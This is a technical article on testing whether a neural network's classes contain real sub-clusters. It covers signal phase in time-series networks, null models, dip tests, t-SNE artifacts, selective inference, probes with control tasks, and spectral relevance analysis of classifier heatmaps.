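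Later arithmetic can remove the difference. If two filters (sets of weights) are a quarter of a cycle apart, their weighted sums are 10 cos(φ − φ₀) and 10 sin(φ − φ₀). The sum of their squares is

100 cos²(φ − φ₀) + 100 sin²(φ − φ₀) = 100

for every phase. Ordinary ReLU networks don't square their values, but they can come fairly close. Four ReLU neurons spaced a quarter of a cycle apart have a total response between 10 and 14.1, so most of the dependence on phase disappears.

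Convolutional networks can remove phase in another way. They apply the same filter at every position along the input, so shifting the signal shifts the responses without changing their values, except near the edges. The shifted responses still carry the phase, but if the network then averages the ReLU responses over one full cycle, the result is about 3.2 wherever the window began. *Joint Time-Frequency Scattering* (2018) uses this kind of averaging in a network with fixed filters, which measures the strength of each wave-like component and averages it over time.

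Removing timing can also remove information that the label depends on. The same work points out that averaging each frequency separately cannot distinguish signals whose components have shifted in time by different amounts. For example, a high note and a low note played together might look the same as the two notes played one after the other. Training might therefore keep some timing information when the task requires it.

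*Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023) says that convolutional networks exploit phase invariance by design, but the invariance depends on what follows the filters. A network can lose accuracy when the signal moves. In *Importance attribution in neural networks by means of persistence landscapes* (2023), a network classified heartbeats stored as 187 values with 98.4% accuracy. When the researchers added 187 zeros to each heartbeat, split at random between its beginning and end, and trained and tested the network again, accuracy fell to 96.8%. The longer input may explain some of the drop, since the experiment changed both length and position.

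### Phase inside trained networks

These calculations suggest that phase should matter most in early layers and fade as later layers combine filters and pool over time. The closest direct evidence is an older study of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks*, Hartmann, Schirrmeister and Ball (2017) trained a separate network for each of 14 people to tell whether the person was moving the left hand, the right hand or both feet, or was resting. The networks averaged 88.6% accuracy.

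The researchers measured sensitivity to phase as follows:

1. They split each recording into waves of different frequencies.
2. They shifted the phase of each frequency by a random amount, the same at every electrode, and rebuilt the recording.
3. They compared each filter's activations before and after the change.
4. For each frequency, they calculated how strongly the size of the shift correlated with the change in activations.

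A similar test varied the amplitude, or strength, of each frequency. Sensitivity to phase was highest in the first of the four layers examined and fell with depth, while sensitivity to amplitude rose. Phase sensitivity vanished in the second layer for high gamma waves (50 to 100 cycles per second), in the third for beta waves (13 to 30) and in the fourth for alpha waves (7 to 13), though in four people it vanished for alpha waves by the third layer. The average correlations were only a few thousandths, so the trend's consistent direction is more informative than its size.

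Pooling probably contributes to this pattern, although Hartmann and colleagues did not test whether it does. After each layer, the network keeps the highest of three neighbouring activations. These three span about 8 milliseconds after the first layer, 24 after the second and 72 after the third. These spans cover roughly half a cycle or more of a typical high gamma, beta and alpha wave, respectively.

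In the first layer, the filters' preferred phases for alpha and beta waves formed two groups half a cycle apart. Two filters with opposite preferred phases can give the same total response to opposite phases and still respond weakly to the phases in between. These are groups of filters, however, and the study did not examine whether the examples within a class formed clusters.

In *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters*, Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) trained a one-dimensional ResNet to classify electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The network learned from a public collection of 21,799 ECGs to recognise normal recordings and four broad types of abnormality. They then took activations from the last three blocks of layers, aligned them in time, and used k-means to divide the moments into 20 clusters.

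The clusters followed the parts of a heartbeat, although the labels described only whole recordings. Three clusters corresponded to the beginning, peak and end of the T-wave, the bump that follows the main spike. The late layers of this network therefore encoded position in the heartbeat cycle. However, each point in the analysis was a moment within a recording, so the study does not show that whole recordings with the same diagnosis separate according to where in the cycle they begin.

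Boubekki and colleagues also recorded what share of each ECG belonged to each cluster, and trained a second classifier on those shares alone. It matched the original network's accuracy (87% versus 86%) and agreed with 93% of its predictions. In a recording of many heartbeats, the shares hardly depend on where the first beat begins. The original network's predictions may therefore depend mainly on which waveforms occur, and little on the starting phase.

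*A Machine-Learning Phase Classification Scheme for Anomaly Detection* (2018) supports the importance of phase less directly. It cuts a fixed number of windows from every period, labels each with its position in the cycle, and trains a convolutional network to predict that position. It merges positions whose windows look too similar to tell apart. This confirms that networks can learn groups based on phase, although this network was explicitly trained to do so.

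*Phase-Driven Generalizable Representation Learning for Nonstationary Time Series Classification* (Mohapatra, Wang and Zhu, 2025) describes a method that varies the phase of training signals and processes phase separately from magnitude. On five datasets of sleep stages, human activities and gestures, the method outperformed the best of 13 alternatives by an average of 5%. Phase evidently matters for classifying new data, but the method combines several changes, so the gain may not come from phase alone, and the comparison doesn't measure clustering within classes.

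### When timing changes a representation but not the answer

In *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, Dikmen (2026) measured how much a small change in timing can alter hidden activity in a spiking network, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. The network was trained to recognise 35 spoken commands. Its input was a table of event counts, arranged by frequency and 5-millisecond time step. For 100 recordings, Dikmen tried every possible way of moving one count to the next or previous step, 725,070 changes in all.

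The answer stayed the same in 96.4% of cases, but in 88.4% of those the output of the network's final block changed. Across all the cases with an unchanged answer, the median difference between the old and new activations was about 65% of the size of the original activations. Among cases with some internal change, the size of that change was barely correlated with the change in the correct class's lead, with a typical rank correlation of 0.05.

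Of the 84 recordings that the network initially classified correctly, 13 had at least one shift that led to a wrong answer. Five of those 13 recordings accounted for 93% of the shifts that caused errors.

Dikmen also tested two smaller spiking networks whose design explains how timing can change without affecting the answer. Their readout receives only the number of pulses from each neuron, counted over the whole recording and over each quarter of it. Moving a pulse within a quarter leaves all these counts the same. Out of about 1.3 million shifts, 89,176 in one network and 72,380 in the other changed the pulses in the last spiking layer but none of the counts. As with the colour of the apples in the first example, the readout cannot detect these differences in timing.

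None of this demonstrates clusters, because the experiments measured only how far each example moved.

### Other things that differ between windows

If the windows of one class form clusters, phase could be the cause, but the identity of the person recorded is another strong candidate. In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) studied three large networks trained on unlabelled EEG recordings. Using four datasets, covering mental arithmetic, sleep deprivation, dementia and stress, they measured how much of the variation in each network's representations was associated with the person's identity.

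In all 12 combinations, a person's identity accounted for 13 to 89 times as much of the variation as it did in random numbers. Further training on the task labels increased its share every time, by 10 to 63 percentage points, even though the task did not require identifying people. In two of the datasets, nearly every person always had the same label, so part of the increase may reflect the label itself. In the other two, everyone contributed recordings under both labels, so the label can't explain the increase.

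Lin and colleagues also removed the directions that a linear probe used to identify the person. In the two datasets where each person had both labels, this improved decoding of the task label by 6 to 12 percentage points, apparently because the separation between people had been interfering with it.

Slow drift might also split a class. EEG recordings made close together in time tend to resemble each other, so a class recorded in several sessions might form one cluster per session. Alexeev and colleagues show how this could happen without any meaningful events in the signal. For a random walk, which moves up or down at random at each step, the expected squared distance between two windows is the window length times the number of steps between their starting points. K-means applied to these expected distances divides the walk into consecutive stretches of nearly equal length.

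Researchers disagree about how much drift affects real EEG classifiers. In some experiments, participants see all the images from one class in a single block, so a network could recognise the block instead of the image. One critique found that this design inflated accuracy by about 50%. *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) responds to that critique with a replication that found inflation of less than 10%. Even that would mean the network had learned something about when a recording was made.

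Windows can also separate because some contain the beginning of an event and others its middle or end. Unlike a split by phase, this does not require a repeating signal. Recording devices can cause the same kind of split if they differ in their noise or in how they cut the data. Shifting every window's starting point would help distinguish these causes, because it should change clusters caused by phase but not those caused by a person or device.

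### Subclasses of sound and shape

Some structure in time-series classifiers clearly comes from sources other than timing and signal phase. Scharenborg, van der Gouw and colleagues (2019), in *The Representation of Speech in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network with three hidden layers to tell vowels from consonants in recordings of Dutch. It classified 85.5% of 10-millisecond frames correctly. In a t-SNE plot of the third layer, frames of the same speech sound tended to lie together. Consonants that block the air completely, such as p and t, were separate from those that let it hiss through a narrow gap, such as s and f. The plot separated consonants less clearly by where in the mouth they are formed.

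The phase of the sound wave probably did not cause these groups, because the network's input was the energy in 24 frequency bands, which omits most phase information. Timing within a speech sound might still matter, since a p consists of a silence followed by a burst, but Scharenborg and colleagues did not separate the silence from the burst. Their evidence is also limited to plots of 1,024 frames. They showed the individual sounds only in the third layer, so the network may only have preserved groups that were already in the input.

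Bohne, Windler and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations*, tested whether a classifier could help recover merged subclasses. For each of three datasets (hand gestures, insect sounds and simulated signals), they merged the 8 to 11 original classes into two, trained a network on the two labels, and computed a saliency map for each signal. A saliency map estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the network's output.

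They then clustered the signals with and without these maps and compared the clusters with the original classes using the adjusted Rand index (1 is a perfect match).

| Dataset | Merged class | Signals alone | Signals and saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | First | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Gestures | Second | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Insect sounds | First | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Insect sounds | Second | 0.01 | 0.17 |
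| Simulated signals | First | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Simulated signals | Second | 0.63 | 0.92 |

The maps improved the match in five of the six cases. This suggests that the networks often relied on different parts of the signal for different subclasses of the same class. The evidence about hidden layers is indirect, because Bohne and colleagues clustered the signals and maps, not the networks' hidden representations. Their method also could not reveal much about phase. It stretched and compressed the signals in time to align them before comparing them, which removes many differences in timing. The insect data consisted of frequency spectra, which did not retain the phase of the sound.

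### A radio receiver with no clusters

Sometimes the variation within a network's representations forms no clusters. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) examined a network that recovers the transmitted bits from a noisy radio signal. They used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and can leave others unclustered. With the settings recommended in earlier work, the standard version of their method left 59 to 97% of the examples unclustered. When they adjusted the settings to cluster more examples, nearly all the examples fell into one large cluster. Two measures of cluster quality were close to zero throughout.

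A UMAP plot of the network's activations showed a continuous band rather than separate groups. The band was ordered by signal-to-noise ratio, which was not among the network's labels. A continuous band makes sense for a radio receiver, because the signal gets worse gradually and no natural point divides good reception from bad.

However, the result does not rule out clusters based on timing. Before clustering, Tuononen and colleagues summarised how often each activation value occurred in each channel of the layer and discarded where it occurred, so two examples with the same activations at different times would have looked identical.

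## How can one tell whether the clusters are real?

K-means with k = 2 will divide even a single group, such as the band of ripening apples. Given 1,000 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it will cut them near zero. The halves have means of about 0.80 and -0.80 and standard deviations of about 0.60, so their means are about 2.6 of those standard deviations apart. Their silhouette score is about 0.55, and a classifier trained to tell them apart is essentially perfect, even on new numbers. Yet there is only one group, and the numbers are densest near the cut.

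Two real groups that far apart would leave a visible dip in the density between them. If two equally large bell curves have standard deviations of 0.60 and means of 0.80 and -0.80, the density halfway between them is about a fifth lower than at the peaks. The density at the cut is therefore a much better test of whether the clusters are real than the distance between them after the cut, which is weak evidence.

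The same thing happens in many dimensions. Researchers often summarise a split into two by its cluster index, the total squared distance of points from their own cluster's centre divided by their total squared distance from the overall centre. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, derive its value for the best possible split of a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud:

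index = 1 − (2/π) × λ₁ / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

The λs are the variances along the cloud's d perpendicular axes, and λ₁ is the largest. In one dimension the index is 0.36, so an arbitrary cut appears to explain 64% of the variation. With 768 equal variances the index is 0.999, so the cut appears to explain only 0.1%. If one axis carries half the total variance, the index is 0.68, and the cut appears to explain 32%. A layer with a few dominant directions can therefore produce a split that looks meaningful even if the layer contains no groups.

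### Gaps that exist only in the picture

t-SNE plots can make this worse by showing an empty space where the data have none. For each point i, t-SNE first calculates how much of its "neighbourhood" belongs to each other point j:

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

Here d_ij is the distance between points i and j, and the sum covers every point except i. The width σ_i is chosen so that each point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. t-SNE then arranges the points on a plane to reproduce these neighbourhoods as closely as possible.

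Adding the same amount to every squared distance doesn't change t-SNE's neighbourhoods, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction that defines them by the same factor. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes these distances to 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette score falls from 0.67 to 0.04, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property to prove that even a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with almost no separation. They also built such an "impostor" dataset from measurements of 2,638 cells, and its plot was very hard to tell from the original plot.

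In the impostor, each point's nearest neighbours are the same as before, so t-SNE exaggerated a weak grouping rather than inventing one. Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can even help, because independent noise in many dimensions has nearly that effect. More worryingly, Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed the squared distances by about 1% at most, and got very different t-SNE plots. They chose those changes deliberately, so ordinary noise may be less harmful. UMAP was similarly unstable on the same points.

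Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, showed how t-SNE can create a gap in the middle of continuous data. They sampled 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds, then moved an extra point in a straight line from one centre to the other. Just before halfway, its best position on the t-SNE plot jumped from one cluster to the other. Because points in the overlap are placed on one side or the other, the plot shows two separate clusters. t-SNE also split a single rolled-up sheet of 1,000 points in two. At low perplexity, it broke data into many small fragments.

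The same happened with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Photographs that were ambiguous to the network appeared inside well-separated clusters, and some photographs of textures, which belong to none of the ten classes, appeared among the points for deer and trucks. Liu and colleagues propose a check that needs no labels, in which one alters each input slightly and measures how far its point moves on the plot. Points that move a long way often mark a false gap.

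Plots can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points in two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. After they added one point at the overall mean, the two clusters disappeared from the plot.

*The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) defends t-SNE and UMAP against critics who called their plots arbitrary. In three collections of single-cell data, a cell's neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP plot predicted its type correctly more than 90% of the time. The figure was below 62% for a plot of the two directions of greatest variance, and for a meaningless plot in the shape of an elephant. But t-SNE and UMAP kept fewer than 40% of each cell's original nearest neighbours, and the cell types had much higher silhouette scores on the plots than in the original data. Lause and colleagues consider this an advantage,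 since distances in many dimensions are noisy. That is reasonable if the aim is to find candidate groups, but it also means that the size of a gap on the plot is not a reliable measure of how separate the groups are in the original data.

### Testing a difference that the clustering created

An ordinary test of whether two clusters' means differ is not valid when the clusters were found in the same data, because the test assumes that the groups were fixed in advance. In the example of the cut bell curve, with 50 points on each side, the difference of 1.6 is about 13 standard errors, which would be overwhelming by ordinary standards. But the cut put high numbers in one group and low numbers in the other, so a large difference was inevitable.

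Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, generated 2,000 artificial datasets, each containing 100 points from a single Gaussian cloud. They divided each dataset into three clusters and tested for a difference between two of them. The ordinary test produced far too many tiny p-values. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no real difference.) Splitting the data did not help, because a cut found in one half still separates the high values from the low values in the other half.

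Gao and colleagues' solution, called selective inference, compares the observed difference only with differences that would have led to the same clusters. In one of their examples, the cluster means are 4 apart. If the two clusters were moved closer together or farther apart, the algorithm would still return them as long as their means were at least 2.8 apart. The p-value is the probability of a distance of at least 4, given that it is at least 2.8. Later papers extend the approach to k-means (*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022)) and to differences in a single feature (*Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023)).

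This test has two drawbacks for hidden layers. The basic version assumes Gaussian noise that is independent and equally strong in every feature, but neurons are usually correlated. The test also checks only whether the clusters' true means differ, which they can do without a gap between the clusters. The redder and greener halves of the ripening apples have different means, so the test could correctly report a difference even though the apples form one continuous band.

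Subclasses defined in advance avoid the circularity. In the merged CIFAR-10 experiment, the labels "airplane" and "dog" existed before anyone looked at the representations, and did not depend on where each image's representation fell. A difference between the two subclasses' means is therefore evidence that the network distinguishes them, though not evidence of a gap between them.

### Is one group enough to explain the data?

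A sensible first step is to see whether a single group would produce an equally good split. SigClust, the method that Huang and colleagues improved, works as follows:

1. Split the class in two with k-means and compute the cluster index.
2. Estimate the variances along the axes of the cloud.
3. Generate many artificial datasets of the same size from one Gaussian cloud with those variances.
4. Split each of these in two and compute its index.
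5. Take as the p-value the share of artificial datasets with a lower index than the real data.

This rules out an elongated Gaussian cloud as the explanation. The cut bell curve and its artificial counterparts all have an index of about 0.36, so SigClust would usually find no evidence of separate clusters.

A low p-value shows only that the data are not one Gaussian cloud. The evenly filled band of apples has an index of 0.25, well below 0.36, so with enough apples SigClust would reject a single group. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that evenly spread or heavy-tailed data can cause this error. Hidden-layer data are especially prone to it because ReLU leaves many values at exactly zero. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (Helgeson and Bair, 2016) replaces the Gaussian with a one-peaked distribution estimated from the data, which seems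 a better default here.

*Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) illustrates that SigClust can also miss small groups. Suppose 2% of a class lies six standard deviations from the rest along a single axis. Separating that 2% gives an index of about 0.59, but k-means can reach a better (lower) index of about 0.51 by splitting the majority instead. Both values are above the 0.36 expected from a single Gaussian, so SigClust finds no evidence of clusters, even though the small group is plainly separate.

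Estimating the variances is hard when there are fewer examples than neurons, as with 200 images of a class in the 2,048-neuron penultimate layer of a ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues show that the original method could produce too many false positives in such cases, particularly if one direction has much more variance than the others. Their combined estimate removes much of this excess.

### Is there more than one peak?

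A test for separate peaks is closer to what most people mean by clusters. The best-known one is the dip test. It compares the data's cumulative distribution F, the share of points below each value, with the closest distribution G that has a single peak:

dip = the minimum, over all one-peaked G, of the maximum over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

If the dip is larger than one-peaked data would plausibly produce, that is evidence of at least two peaks. The cut bell curve and the evenly filled band both count as one-peaked.

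The dip test works in one dimension, so it requires choosing a direction. Choosing the one that looks most divided would make the test circular again. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) describes "dip hunting", which clusters one part of the data to find a promising direction, then runs the dip test along that direction on the other part. Splitting the data failed for the difference in means, but it works here because the new points are not divided into clusters before the test. If they come from a single bell curve, they still form a single bell curve along the chosen direction. Different random splits can give different p-values, so the paper also describes a way to combine the p-values from many splits.

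Other versions of the dip test do not require choosing a direction. *A Multivariate Unimodality Test Harnessing the Dip Statistic of Mahalanobis Distances* (2023) uses many random projections, and *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) applies the dip test to the distances between all pairs of points. In clustered data, these distances tend to have one peak for pairs within a cluster and another for pairs in different clusters.

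Data with a single peak can still contain two groups. The sum of two equally large bell curves with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Groups closer than that may still correspond to different kinds of example, but counting peaks won't reveal them.

### How many clusters?

Any method for choosing the number of clusters, k, should be able to return k = 1. The silhouette score is undefined for a single cluster, so choosing the k with the highest score always gives at least two. The gap statistic avoids this by comparing how tight the clusters are at each k, including k = 1, with the tightness expected from data without clusters.

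*M3C* generated data with no clusters and applied two popular methods that make no such comparison. Both methods choose k by how consistently examples are grouped together. When k could range from 2 to 10, one method chose ten clusters and the other chose two.

### Does the structure come back?

Real clusters should reappear in new examples. For a neural network, these should be ones it wasn't trained on, because a network can arrange its training images differently from new ones.

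Resampling provides a further check. Sorooshyari, Rivas and Tibshirani (2026), in *ERICA*, cluster a large random part of the data, assign the remaining points to the resulting clusters, and repeat this many times. They calculate how often each point is assigned to its most common cluster, and average this over the points in each cluster. In three datasets of gene activity in breast tumours, they found cases where the clusters were not reproducible, contrary to some earlier studies.

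Low stability is a good reason to reject a set of clusters, but high stability is much weaker evidence that they are real. Sorooshyari and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. With plenty of data, k-means splits a single bell curve centred on zero at nearly the same place every time, so only points near the cut change clusters. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) explains that k-means is stable whenever one solution is clearly better than all others, whether or not k matches the number of groups. It is unstable when several solutions are equally good, which happens when the data are symmetrical. Stability scores also change with k even in data without clusters, so they too must be compared with scores from artificial data drawn from a single group.

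Training the network again from different random weights shows whether a split depends on the starting weights, which resampling can't test. A split that does depend on them describes one network more than it describes the data. Researchers can compare runs by which images end up together, since the images are the same in each run even though the neurons don't correspond. Nguyen and Kornblith did this and found little agreement in most layers. The result can also depend on when the clusters are measured. In most of their experiments, the match between clusters and subclasses fluctuated substantially during training, though with one set of shuffled classes it was mostly steady after the first quarter.

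### Telling a band or a ring from separate groups

None of the tests so far can by itself distinguish real groups from every continuous shape. The table shows the results of three of them on simple cases, each of which k-means split in two. The third column gives the index that a Gaussian cloud with the same variances would have.

| Shape | Cluster index | Index for one Gaussian | Peaks along the line between centres | Same cut in new samples? |
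|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 | Yes |
| Evenly filled band | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1 (flat) | Yes |
| Ring | 0.59 | 0.68 | 2 | No |
| Ring stretched to twice its width | 0.35 | 0.49 | 2 | Yes |
| Two groups, 6 standard deviations apart | 0.10 | 0.36 | 2 | Yes |

The dip test shows that the band has no separate clusters, and it should do the same for similar continuums, such as the radio receiver's signal quality. It fails on the ring, because a ring's points are densest at the two ends when projected onto a line. A stability test shows that clusters in a perfectly round ring are arbitrary, because cutting the ring in half works equally well at any angle. If the angle varies at random, two cuts disagree on about a quarter of the points on average, even after the clusters are matched as well as possible. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) describes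 such perfect symmetry as extremely unlikely in real data, but windows of a repeating signal come close to it.

The stretched ring passes all three tests, just as two real groups would. This is a problem for work on signal phase, because short windows of a sine wave form exactly this shape. One can distinguish the two cases by looking for a route between the clusters that moves from example to example in short steps. On a ring of radius 1 with 200 evenly spaced examples, the cluster centres are about 1.3 apart, but steps of 0.03 are enough to get from one cluster to the other. Between separate groups, at least one step has to be long. In a real layer, noise in hundreds of directions can make even close neighbours look distant, so this works best after projecting the examples onto a few directions chosen from other data. A few stray examples can also connect real groups, so the density along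 the route is more informative than its longest step.

If the phase of each window is known, plotting the examples against phase is even simpler. A continuous ring has examples at every phase, with no gaps in the representation between neighbouring phases. If the examples cover only two phases, the gap may come from how the recordings were cut.

### Did training produce the groups?

Clusters can pass every test above even if they were already present in the inputs. Researchers should therefore repeat the analysis on the raw inputs and on the same network with its initial random weights.

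Comparison with the untrained network matters because random layers preserve much of the structure in their input. In a wide layer of ReLU neurons with random Gaussian weights and no bias terms, two inputs at right angles get representations about 71 degrees apart. Well-separated groups in the input will therefore usually remain separate. If the groups are equally clear in the untrained network, training has at most preserved them. If they appear or sharpen only after training, that is evidence that training contributed, and measurements at several points during training can show when the change happened.

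Silhouette scores for raw images and for a network's penultimate layer are hard to compare directly, because noise in extra dimensions lowers the score even if the groups are the same. A CIFAR image has 3,072 input values, while the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 has 512. It is fairer to compare each representation with its own one-group null model, or to measure how well its clusters match known subclasses.

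### Allowing for the search

Testing 20 classes in 50 layers means 1,000 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 50 would come out positive even if no class contained any groups. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.00005. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) uses a stricter version of this correction when applying the dip test to every feature. Thresholds this small are a problem for methods based on simulation, because 1,000 artificial datasets can't distinguish a p-value of 0.0005 from one of 0.00005. One can run more simulations, or fit a curve to their results and use it to estimate the tail of the distribution.

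Neighbouring layers usually have similar representations, so Bonferroni's correction is often too strict. One can instead choose the class, layer and number of clusters on one set of examples, then run a single test on another.

To search for clusters within clusters, Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, test a tree of clusters from the top down and continue below a split only if it was significant. They also scale the threshold with the size of the branch, so smaller branches face a stricter test. With 150 points and an overall threshold of 0.05, the p-value for a branch of 96 points must be below 0.05 × 95/149, or about 0.032. Stopping at the first failure matters because half of a Gaussian cloud is not itself Gaussian. If someone cut a bell curve at zero and tested the upper half, a significant result could correctly show that the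 half is not Gaussian, but it would not be evidence of separate groups.

### What to report

Sorooshyari and colleagues suggest six questions for any cluster analysis, including whether different algorithms agree, which clusters are most reproducible, and which points don't clearly belong anywhere. For clusters inside a neural network's classes, a report should contain at least:

- the number of examples, and whether the network trained on them
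- the layer and training step, any rescaling of the representations, and how many classes, layers and settings the researchers tried
- the clustering algorithm, the rule for choosing k, and the size of each cluster
- the one-group null model, with its result next to the real one
- a histogram along the separating direction, for examples that played no part in choosing it
- stability under resampling, and agreement between training runs
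- the same measurements for the raw input and the untrained network
- a check for continuous routes between the clusters, especially if the data come from a repeating signal

A t-SNE or UMAP plot can accompany these results, with its perplexity or equivalent setting stated, but it can't replace any of them.

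## How can one find out what a cluster encodes and whether the network uses it?

If a class passes those tests, researchers can look at examples and train probes to form a hypothesis about what distinguishes its sub-clusters. They can then intervene on the input, the representation or the training data to test whether the network responds to that property or uses it.

### Finding a name for the difference

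The first step is to look at examples from each sub-cluster. A random selection is better than the examples nearest the centres, which make the difference look clearer than it is. The next step is to test any proposed description of the sub-clusters blind. If those within an apple class seem to be "red" and "green", someone who can't see the cluster assignments should be able to sort new apple images into them by colour.

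Recorded metadata, such as the camera, date or place, can reveal differences between clusters that people would miss by eye. But several properties may match the clusters equally well. If all the pictures of red apples were taken with one camera and all the pictures of green apples with another, colour and camera both match perfectly. Separating them requires a picture that breaks the pattern, such as one of a red apple taken with the second camera.

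Linear probes can test whether a suspected property is decodable, but the probe's target has to suit the property. Signal phase φ is circular, so 359 degrees is next to 1 degree, and a linear probe that predicts the angle itself will fail where the angle wraps from 360 degrees back to 0. Predicting cos φ and sin φ avoids this.

### What a probe's accuracy is worth

A probe can also succeed by memorising. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the first layer of ELMo, a language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict that instead. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy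 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. This measure is unrelated to the selectivity of single neurons.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the representation. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than the first, but higher selectivity (31.4).

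Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a way to check probes, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind them. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe tested, although other evidence in the paper suggested otherwise. A word's representation encodes which word it is, and the word determines the random label, so a high control score may reflect the representation as well as the probe.

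The best control depends on what else the probe could detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than the control with shuffled labels, so they had decoded more than position. For signals cut into windows, the same controls can use the recording instead of the position.

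Even a probe that passes these controls may reveal little about what training achieved. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated inputs that depended on two hidden numbers. A linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 neurons. They therefore also predicted the representation from the two numbers, and measured how much of its variance the numbers could explain. With 1,024 neurons, the share was 99% after training with weight decay, 78% after training without it, and about 20% with no training.

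For sub-clusters, the reverse test shows how much of the variation within a class a proposed name explains. Suppose the apples form two equal-sized sub-clusters, one for each colour, centred on (3, 1) and (3, -1), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. Colour then explains 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 67%, of the variance within the class. If we add ten neurons that vary for other reasons, each with a variance of 1, the share drops to 9%, though colour is as easy to decode as before.

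None of these checks can show that the network uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. Tense could not help with this task, yet a probe recovered the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on an equally large set with mixed tenses.

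Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 61% for both networks, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In a simpler test, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to compare the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the c well above chance, especially in larger representations. The researchers conclude that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one.

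### Which parts of the input drove the decision

Attribution methods, which include saliency maps, trace the network's answer back to parts of the input. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used one to look for different ways of reaching the same label. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, works as follows:

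1. Make a heatmap for every image in the class. Starting from the class score, divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels. If a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2, they receive 7.5 and 2.5.
2. Shrink every heatmap to the same small size, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours. The number of neighbours is about the logarithm of the number of images.
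4. Compute the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. W has a 1 for every linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and D records each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal.
5. List the eigenvalues of L from smallest to largest and look for a sudden jump. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups.
6. Assign the heatmaps to groups using the eigenvectors, then inspect each group.

Step 5 works because every group with no links to the rest contributes one eigenvalue of exactly zero. Four heatmaps linked only in two pairs have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a link of weight 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, so the jump still comes after the second eigenvalue.

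Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to photographs of horses from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image collection. It found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings. In the other two, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones, it relied on a source tag, a line of text naming where the picture came from. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag. When the researchers removed the tag from one of these photographs, the classifier no longer recognised a horse, and when they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier classified the picture as a horse.

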